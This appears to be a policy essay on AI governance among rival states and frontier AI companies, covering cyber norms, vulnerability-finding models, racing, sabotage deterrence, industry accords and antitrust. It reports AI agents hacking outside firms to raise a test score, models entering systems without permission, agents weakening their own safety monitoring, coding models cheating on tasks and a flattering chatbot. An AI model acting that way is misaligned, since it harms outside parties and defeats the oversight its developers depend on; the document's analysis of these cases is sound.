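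As AI improves, criminals and small states will be able to do things that once required a major intelligence agency. A limit between two major powers would still spare each the harm that the other might do, but victims would find it harder to tell who attacked them. Having more suspects makes it easier for a guilty government to deny responsibility and raises the risk that a victim will retaliate against an innocent one. FireEye has already found that patriotic hackers could be indistinguishable from government forces during territorial disputes.

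Rivals also have a stronger reason to help each other when outsiders become more capable. Nye notes that states sometimes use criminals as cover but share an interest in not being manipulated by them. The UN norms on assisting victims and not sheltering attackers serve that interest without requiring any government to give up its own spying. This may be why ransomware was a popular topic at the July 2026 plenary, although delegations could not agree on an agenda even for that.

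The norms are least useful when nobody intended the attack. Under them, a state should not "knowingly" support an operation or "intentionally" damage infrastructure. If an AI system escaped from a test, like the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face, and damaged a foreign power station, the government of the country where it was running would have broken neither rule. The victim would have only that government's word that it was an accident. The norm on responding to requests for help would still apply, and the victim's government could at least use the UN's directory to find out whom to call.

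## Defence, racing and sabotage as alternatives to agreement

A government that fears what a rival could do with AI can repair its own systems, try to stay so far ahead that the rival can't do it much harm, or disrupt the rival's programme. None of these options requires the rival's consent or depends on the rival keeping a promise. An agreement is worth negotiating only where these options would work badly, cost too much or create dangers of their own.

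### Finding the flaws first

A model that can break into software can also help repair it. When Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave defenders early access so that they could search their own code. They included eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

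The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers had fixed both by the time Anthropic described them. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic fingerprint and promised to release the details once they were fixed.

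Defence has large advantages over an agreement here. Once a flaw is repaired, no rival government, criminal gang or runaway model can use it, whereas a treaty binds only its members. Defence is also quicker to start, which matters because Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Governments seldom negotiate anything that fast.

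The main difficulty is that finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2026, and the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and patching them. Finding a flaw without fixing it leaves the system as exposed as before. Publishing a patch can even endanger people who are slow to install it, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw.

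In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that power grids and water systems may go unpatched for years or decades because they can't stop for an update or the software's maker has gone out of business. A web browser that updates often is much safer. They are even more pessimistic about engineered diseases, which could spread long before a vaccine exists. A government might therefore rely on patches to protect its office computers but still want a promise from its rivals about the power grid.

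### Who gets the tools

Early access for some organisations makes exposure less equal. None of the organisations that Anthropic added in June was Chinese. Chinese users benefit from repairs to widely used software, but those repairs don't protect programs that only Chinese organisations use. American companies also learned of flaws before anyone had fixed them, and Anthropic was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether all those flaws would be repaired or whether some would be kept for use against them.

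*Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. On June 24, 360 said it had developed tools to match the model, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Zhou's company sells protection against hackers, so it gains from alarm about them. But *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, though he did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

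This resembles what Jervis called the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe. In the earlier calculation, a side that can defend itself well enough no longer wants a ban. The less protected side should want a ban more strongly, but 360 responded to Mythos by building something similar.

The American head start may be short. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a founder of the Chinese company Z.ai said in June that China would match Mythos before the end of the year. It also cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. If they imposed such limits, American defenders could in turn lack a tool that their rivals had. The two countries would then be more equally exposed, and an agreement would be more attractive to both, but only because both could do more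 damage.

Even organisations that receive access can't be sure of keeping it. In June Anthropic released two successors to Mythos Preview. It gave Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners and released Fable 5 to the public with its cybersecurity and biology abilities blocked. Within days the American government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both. To comply, the company had to switch them off for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said that officials had given it evidence only of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. By October it was offering a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to approved security professionals. But electricity companies abroad had now seen that the American government could quickly take away such a defence, which gives their governments a reason to want a model of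 their own.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies and divert money from repairing old infrastructure. These repairs deserve more attention than they get in arguments over access, because a water company that replaces a thirty-year-old control system becomes safer without making any other country feel threatened.

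### Staying in front

Anthropic concluded from Mythos that "the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Zhou reached the equivalent conclusion for China. The reasoning is that if AI will be dangerous whatever anyone agrees, the country with the best models will find its own weaknesses first, can threaten to retaliate, and can later set rules from a position of strength, while a country that slows down depends on its rival's goodwill.

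Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines one version of this argument, that governments should drop safety rules to win the race. This version assumes that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers down considerably, and that the country ends up safer overall. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false.

The evidence is strongest that a lead in AI is hard to keep. Abiri cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. In June 2026 a Chinese open-source model, GLM-5.2, matched models like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Rivals can also catch up by theft, as research at the RAND Corporation found that the leading companies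 were years away from reliable protection against skilled state hackers.

A short lead can still be useful. Mythos, for example, gave some defenders a few months to find flaws before similar models spread. A lead could matter far more if AI systems took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which this makes progress ten times faster, so a country that got there six months before its rival would gain the equivalent of five years of development. This possibility most worries people who favour racing, and past gaps between chatbots are little guide to it. But racing would also be most dangerous to the winner in this case, since Hendrycks and colleagues think that a country that automated research at full speed would probably lose control of the result.

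Abiri's evidence that rules don't slow developers is weaker. In one survey, 67% of the participants in a pilot of the US government's voluntary risk framework said that it streamlined their work. A separate study found a 15% increase in funding for financial technology companies that joined a supervised testing scheme. Both are little evidence about the effects of mandatory tests on the most powerful models. Careful testing takes time, which gives companies in a hurry a reason to shorten it.

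The argument against deregulation holds even if safety testing delays releases. Suppose a proper test takes two months. If both countries skip it, each releases its models two months earlier, neither gains ground on the other, and both run less safe systems. Racing is a better choice than agreement for at most one of them, because it requires staying well ahead of the other. That country must also be able to use its lead to protect itself, and to do both without creating a danger as serious as the one it fears.

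### Would a faster race be safer?

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and RAND asked several specialists whether a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would make war more likely. The specialists give conflicting answers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

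Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, argues that competition makes companies careless. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Companies that once held models back for many months later gave outside testers a few days or weeks. Brundage concedes that better testing methods explain part of this change, but says those methods should also have caught more problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding models widely cheated on the problems people gave them.

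These were minor failures in consumer products. Brundage fears that the same haste will spread to military systems, where two automated defences might escalate a clash before any human understood it. Little direct evidence supports this, since armies have different incentives from companies and are often slow to adopt new technology. But a general who believes the enemy's systems react in seconds will also find it hard to insist on human approval.

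Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are to building it. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. Kreps compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the period, and AGI might then help governments predict how an opponent would react to a blockade or a sanction.

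The argument depends on governments being able to observe each other's progress through published tests and the size of their computing facilities. Kreps admits that a country could lose by opening up while its rival stayed secret. So speed reduces uncertainty only if racing countries stay fairly open, and racing gives them a reason for secrecy. The nuclear comparison is also ambiguous. By the 1970s the superpowers had become less likely to go to war by accident, but they had also spent years building hotlines and negotiating limits, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came simply from an uncertain phase ending.

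In the same collection, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest a way to reduce uncertainty without going faster. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and require features, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military systems recognisable. This would ease the worst fears about ordinary commercial models, but a government planning a surprise would have a strong incentive to omit the watermark.

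James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, questions how much a country would gain by winning a race to AGI. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and Fearon doubts that AGI will change this. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random or even put missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Even perfect missile defence would not be enough, because a country could smuggle in a bomb.

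Fearon's example is North Korea. The United States has a vastly larger economy and thousands more warheads, yet it can't safely invade and hasn't been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. If AGI made a country much richer still, its position against a nuclear rival would be similar. In terms of the earlier model, Fearon thinks governments overestimate both the gain from winning the race and the harm from losing it. That weakens the case for racing and also the case for a broad ban on advanced AI, at least as a way for rival governments to protect themselves from each other. Fearon sees more scope for cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, though dual-use research would make any limits hard to enforce.

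This seems right about invasion, but countries can lose a great deal without being invaded. AI could help a leading country damage its rival's infrastructure or win a fight over territory that neither side would risk nuclear war to hold. Fearon also says little about AI that escapes human control, and a nuclear arsenal would not deter a system that had no cities to lose. Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that a government that wrongly expected its deterrent to fail could still attack.

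### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote a strategy based on that fear with a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. Their paper argues that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence, because a rival that kept control of it could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expected this would not start one. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and says it already exists.

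MAIM works only if rivals can detect a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that rivals can, because large data centres are visible from space and spies could read most AI companies' internal messages by exploiting one unknown flaw in an iPhone or Slack. Barnett and Scher (2025) agree in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that such bids are probably easy to detect as long as the best models need many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change.

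A harder problem is knowing what counts as a bid for dominance. Everyone would recognise a nuclear launch, but a company automating its research might look from outside like one with many customers, because the same chips can do both jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps carried out by AI, as in Scher's proposal. That might work eventually, but they call the inspection technology speculative, so it can't support their claim that MAIM already exists.

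Rivals also have to be able to stop the project. The paper describes increasingly violent methods. Spies would first steal information. Hackers or bribed employees could then secretly corrupt the training data, the model or the chips, so that the finished system performed badly. If this failed, a state could openly attack the cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

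The less escalatory forms of sabotage may not stay available. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better AI could make leading projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. Only missiles would then remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The strategy also has conflicting security requirements. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to guard their models well enough to keep them from terrorists, while Barnett and Scher note that MAIM needs security weak enough for rival states to get in. Some range of security levels may meet both requirements, since states are better hackers than terrorists, but nobody knows how wide that range is or how long it will last.

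Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a country can't protect everything. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could push the cost of the project to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They also propose that states formally agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. This is a fair answer on whether data centres can be protected from bombs, but it is less convincing on how long an attack would delay a project, because ruining one training run doesn't destroy what the researchers know. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a bomb through a larger and more secret programme. Sabotage could similarly lead states to hide their AI projects, which would undermine the first premise.

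Finally, the country that is racing has to believe the threat. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power at home. If Fearon is right that a country with nuclear weapons can survive coming second, leaders who ordered such an attack would be taking an enormous risk to prevent something their country could survive. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might not even want to stop an American project, because they could let the Americans do the expensive research and then copy it.

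These doubts have some historical support. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not do so, although China was far weaker, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The paper responds that superintelligence would be worse than one more nuclear state, because it might locate hidden submarines or make missile defence work. States could also rely on cyberattacks, which are easier to threaten than air strikes because they carry less risk of war.

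But an attack that nobody can trace does little to deter others. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, worked partly because Iran did not know for some time that it was under attack. To deter a project in advance, a state would have to reveal what it could do, and the target could then look for the weakness and fix it. MAIM is therefore more plausible as a description of what frightened governments might try than as a reliable deterrent to racing.

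### How a threat of sabotage could end

A threat of sabotage could lead a country to accept inspections it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival will sabotage its largest AI project, causing a loss of 10. Its expected loss is 3. If admitting inspectors would cause a loss of 2 through delays and leaked secrets but reduce the chance of sabotage to 5%, the total expected loss would fall to 2.5, and the government should let them in. The transparency–security trade-off still applies, because inspectors might also learn how to attack the site. If that meant the chance of sabotage fell only to 15%, the total would be 3.5, and the government should keep them out.

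Sabotage could also help to enforce an agreement. The earlier model relied on a rival's ability to retaliate after being cheated, which fails if the cheat can win the whole contest. A state that could sabotage a secret project before it was finished could act before it had lost. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and say that without the threat of force, states would break their treaties. They also suggest joint off-switches that would let states shut down projects together. Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt, likewise hope that a period of mutual threats could lead to a verified agreement, and ask what promises of non-aggression or shared benefits would make that possible.

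The threat of sabotage could lead to war even when no sabotage has occurred. Large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as useful cover for saboteurs, but engineers could also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. A government that blamed its rival might retaliate against the rival's data centres, and the rival, having done nothing, would see an unprovoked attack. Clear rules about which response follows which act would not help, because the two sides would disagree about who had acted first.

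Time pressure would make this worse. A country that thought it was months from success would have reason to hurry or hide its work, and its rival would have reason to strike before the chance disappeared. Mueller notes that the leading country might also attack first, to remove its rival's means of sabotage. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both under mutual threats of sabotage and in an American race for dominance. However, they think the slower pace of development under threats of sabotage would reduce the danger of losing control of AI.

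Brundage, too, would allow the threat of force as a last resort, but only against a country that had broken safety standards agreed in advance. With such standards, a government would know which projects might provoke an attack, and its rival could act on something more definite than a guess about what was happening inside a data centre. States that want to rely on the threat of sabotage therefore have a reason to negotiate first about what would justify an attack.

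## Agreements among competing AI companies

A government that fears a rival's AI project can threaten to sabotage it. A company can't lawfully do that to a competitor, so it has to defend itself, stay ahead, make a deal or ask a government to restrain everyone. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, have mainly made deals with each other on warnings and other matters that require little sacrifice. They have turned to governments for measures that would slow them down.

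### What the companies fear in common

Every frontier AI company could be harmed by another company's accident, theft of its models, misuse by customers, or distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an existing one). The companies are not equally exposed to all of these risks.

| Danger | Who is more exposed | What companies have agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's accident | Similar for new laws, but lawsuits mostly hit the company responsible | A voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits |
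| Theft of models | Companies with the best unpublished models | To warn each other of threats |
| Distillation | Leaders more than followers | To share information that helps detect it |
| Misuse by customers | Similar for companies selling similar models | To share information about flaws in safeguards |

One AI company's trouble can quickly spread to its rivals. Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that an American order in June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for twenty days, and that officials then restricted OpenAI's too.

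A company exposed in this way may still be careless. Suppose skipping a safety test wins a company sales worth 2 from its competitors but adds a 10% chance of an accident, after which new rules would cost every company 15. The company gains 2 and expects to lose 1.5, so it skips the test. If four companies do this, the chance of at least one accident is 34%, each expects to lose about 5, and none wins sales from the others. All four would be better off if they agreed to run the test. They wouldn't need an agreement if the company that caused an accident lost a further 15 in damages and customers, because skipping the test would then cost it 3 on average, more than the 2 it gains.

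Leading AI companies have more reason than their followers to restrict distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. A company that is behind may gain more from copying than it loses from being copied, and would then have no selfish reason to accept a ban. The leading American companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, but each does so through its own terms of service, not through an agreement with the others. When they cooperate against Chinese copying, they are acting against a common enemy, and none of them gives up anything it wants to do.

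Misuse is different because a criminal whom one company turns away can try another. Each company's safeguards therefore prevent more harm if its competitors have good ones too. However, the victims are mostly members of the public, so the companies share the blame and the risk of regulation more than the harm itself.

### Sharing warnings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023 to work on safety. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models and safeguards, about threats such as attempts to break in, and about worrying new capabilities. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the forum to help each other detect distillation.

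This is the most formal agreement the companies have made with each other, but it doesn't limit what they build or release. Like a hotline between governments, it requires little of its members. A company that finds a new trick for getting around safeguards loses almost nothing by telling the others, and it may need their warning next time. Reporting a dangerous new capability is harder, because it shows competitors how advanced the company's research is. Outsiders can't see how much the members share, so they can't tell whether members hold back the more sensitive warnings. Elon Musk's xAI was not a member when the others signed.

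In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined four OpenAI models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. Both companies published unflattering results, which is encouraging. But they tested models that customers could already use, so neither had to reveal much. Inspecting a competitor's unreleased models would run into the transparency–security trade-off.

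### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, in tests of its unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptography that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before any AI found them. The newer "post-quantum" standards from the American standards agency NIST rely on different mathematics and aren't affected. The companies had told the US government, and they said the public faced no immediate threat.

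Official warnings three days earlier had been less consistent. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the companies and the government then coordinated their statements to calm people.

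The companies did not disclose the affected algorithms, their own methods, or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they restricted access to the findings. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail. One was on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them was safe.

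Shared vulnerability explains the decision to withhold fairly well. Because both companies had found weaknesses, one company's silence might have achieved little if the other had published. Publication would have brought scientific credit but endangered networks that both companies and their customers depend on. As with blinding lasers, though, the companies gave up little by holding back compared with the possible harm. They also worked out with the government what to disclose and when, so we can't tell how much of their caution was due to officials.

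Each company's other measures depend even less on what the other does. Both are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, with critical systems finishing earlier. This is a defensive measure that would benefit each company even if it acted alone. Both are also strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards restrict their products, but the companies announced no common standard and no way to check each other.

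The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Their statement announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. So the companies accepted secrecy but defended continuing the research, with an argument that critics also make against slowing AI in general.

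Secrecy leaves outside organisations that can't replace all their cryptography at once with little help in deciding what to replace first. The Rupture Brief points out, for example, that it is unclear from the statement whether the weaknesses affect elliptic-curve mathematics, which Bitcoin's signatures rely on.

### Public calls to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for federal rules before the summer's accidents became public. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint that would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones, according to Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology. About a week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

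In late July employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures when The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported on it, and later passed 1,300. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*). Someone who thinks a slowdown might be necessary one day could sign this without wanting one now.

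Amodei went further on September 12 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei had thought in January that a slowdown was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. In the essay, he wrote that he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to design its successors and because OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

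The essay proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators and giving them access similar to that of employees. By the end of the day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk had publicly backed the call. Altman also said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

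That commitment matters, but it only lets evaluators observe on site, and a company can still train its next model as fast as before. Puel calls Anthropic's unilateral steps modest. Hassabis and Musk expressed support, but this committed their companies to even less. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, had dissented two days before the essay appeared.

On September 29, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Under its terms, as reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety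 standards.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties and sets no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang probably signed because the accord required so little. Still, it covers more American companies than the evaluator promises do, and a company that ignored it would have to explain why to the White House.

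In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would directly restrict the speed of AI development. It would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. By then, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators and said it had taken other first steps towards following the plan voluntarily.

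### What the accidents changed

The breach of Hugging Face is a good test of whether accidents make rivals more cautious, because it was alarming and became public quickly. OpenAI's models hacked both Hugging Face and another technology company, Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its own training. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on September 1 that its new Astra model had crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities at first.

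These were real restrictions, but OpenAI had reason to adopt them whatever its competitors did. A company whose models have just hacked an outside party risks lawsuits and further damage if it carries on as before. The pause therefore shows that an accident can change the behaviour of the company responsible, but it provides little evidence about how other companies would behave.

Competitors responded mainly with disclosures and warnings. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and called for "collective action", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). By this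 they meant better defence, and they expected to keep building models that could attack as well as defend. The day before the warning, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, including a breach of an Australian Medicare data portal that the Australian government didn't hear about until September. These cases happened before the Hugging Face breach became public, so they aren't evidence of whether OpenAI became more careful afterwards. Publishing them suggests that the company became more open about accidents, though slowly. But the underlying problem had not gone away. On October 20, OpenAI described two later cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

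Evidence also suggests that fear of an accident did not make OpenAI careful enough beforehand. The New York Times reported on September 29 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the hacking began. OpenAI launched a set of more independent AI products the same day. Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

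The breach seems to have influenced Amodei, who cites it as a reason for calling for a slowdown, but Anthropic was already moving in that direction. In June its research institute published an essay arguing that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. The breach probably sped up an effort that had already begun, as India's nuclear test did with the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

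Amodei offers another explanation of why safety practices spread, which doesn't depend on fear of accidents. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says that competitors then become much more interested in those practices. If that is right, OpenAI might have matched the evaluator promise partly to compete for staff. Competition for staff would be a useful pressure, but it works best for practices that employees admire and that cost little, whereas delaying a profitable model is expensive.

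### Why companies ask governments to bind them

A company can slow down alone, but it will lose ground if its competitors don't do the same, and it can't easily find out whether they have. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, yet Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). A competitor that secretly used an unreleased model to automate its research might gain a lead that no later retaliation could undo.

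Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could reduce this problem by reporting whether a company was keeping its promises without revealing its other secrets to competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that this would work. Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks tolerate supervisors only because the law requires it and regulators can impose large fines. Evaluators on ordinary pay would be tempted to apply for jobs at the company they were checking, while well-paid ones would depend on its money. Karpf also quotes another critic's point that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

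This is a serious objection to voluntary evaluators, but a much weaker one to the legally required evaluators in Amodei's November plan. If a regulator chose and paid the evaluators, a company could no longer dismiss them for writing an unfavorable report. A law could also impose fines for cheating, so companies wouldn't have to rely on threatening to race again.

A pact between Anthropic and OpenAI would leave out Meta, xAI and any new American company, and each could use the pause to catch up. An American law would bind all of them, including companies that never wanted a deal. It would not bind Chinese companies, which is why Amodei's plan has an international part.

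The other obstacle is antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products looks much like one. In June, Felstead (2026) argued in the legal publication Lawfare that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. Talks about safety can be legal. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns, which helps explain why companies are more comfortable sharing warnings than agreeing on the pace of development. But defending against even a weak lawsuit is expensive, and plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

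On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

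The case looks weak on those statements alone. Plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour is not enough. Amodei's request for a waiver suggests that the companies had not yet made a deal. Altman's remark could mean that OpenAI was willing to coordinate without permission, but it could equally mean that it would improve its safety on its own. The subscribers would also have to show harm, which is difficult if the companies kept releasing models at the usual speed. Still, the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against discussing speed with competitors.

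Asking the government for a law is legally much safer for competitors than making a private agreement. Under a doctrine dating from a 1961 Supreme Court case about railways, competitors may lobby together for legislation even if it would hurt their rivals. Antitrust law therefore gives companies a reason to campaign publicly for restrictions instead of agreeing on them privately, so their appeals to the government are not good evidence that they would refuse a private deal if one were legal.

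Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate, and that the administration dismissed the idea. Amodei had publicly asked for a narrower exemption for safety talks. Regulators could promise not to sue over such talks, but only Congress could protect the companies from private suits like the one brought by the subscribers. An American exemption would not apply in Europe, and Constantin notes that companies there have nobody to ask for a waiver.

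### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, had already written that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting the leading companies from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

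Karpf makes the most careful version of the argument. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in September and preparing to go public. It wanted the government to require everyone to adopt testing practices that Anthropic already followed, which would cost its competitors more than it would cost Anthropic.

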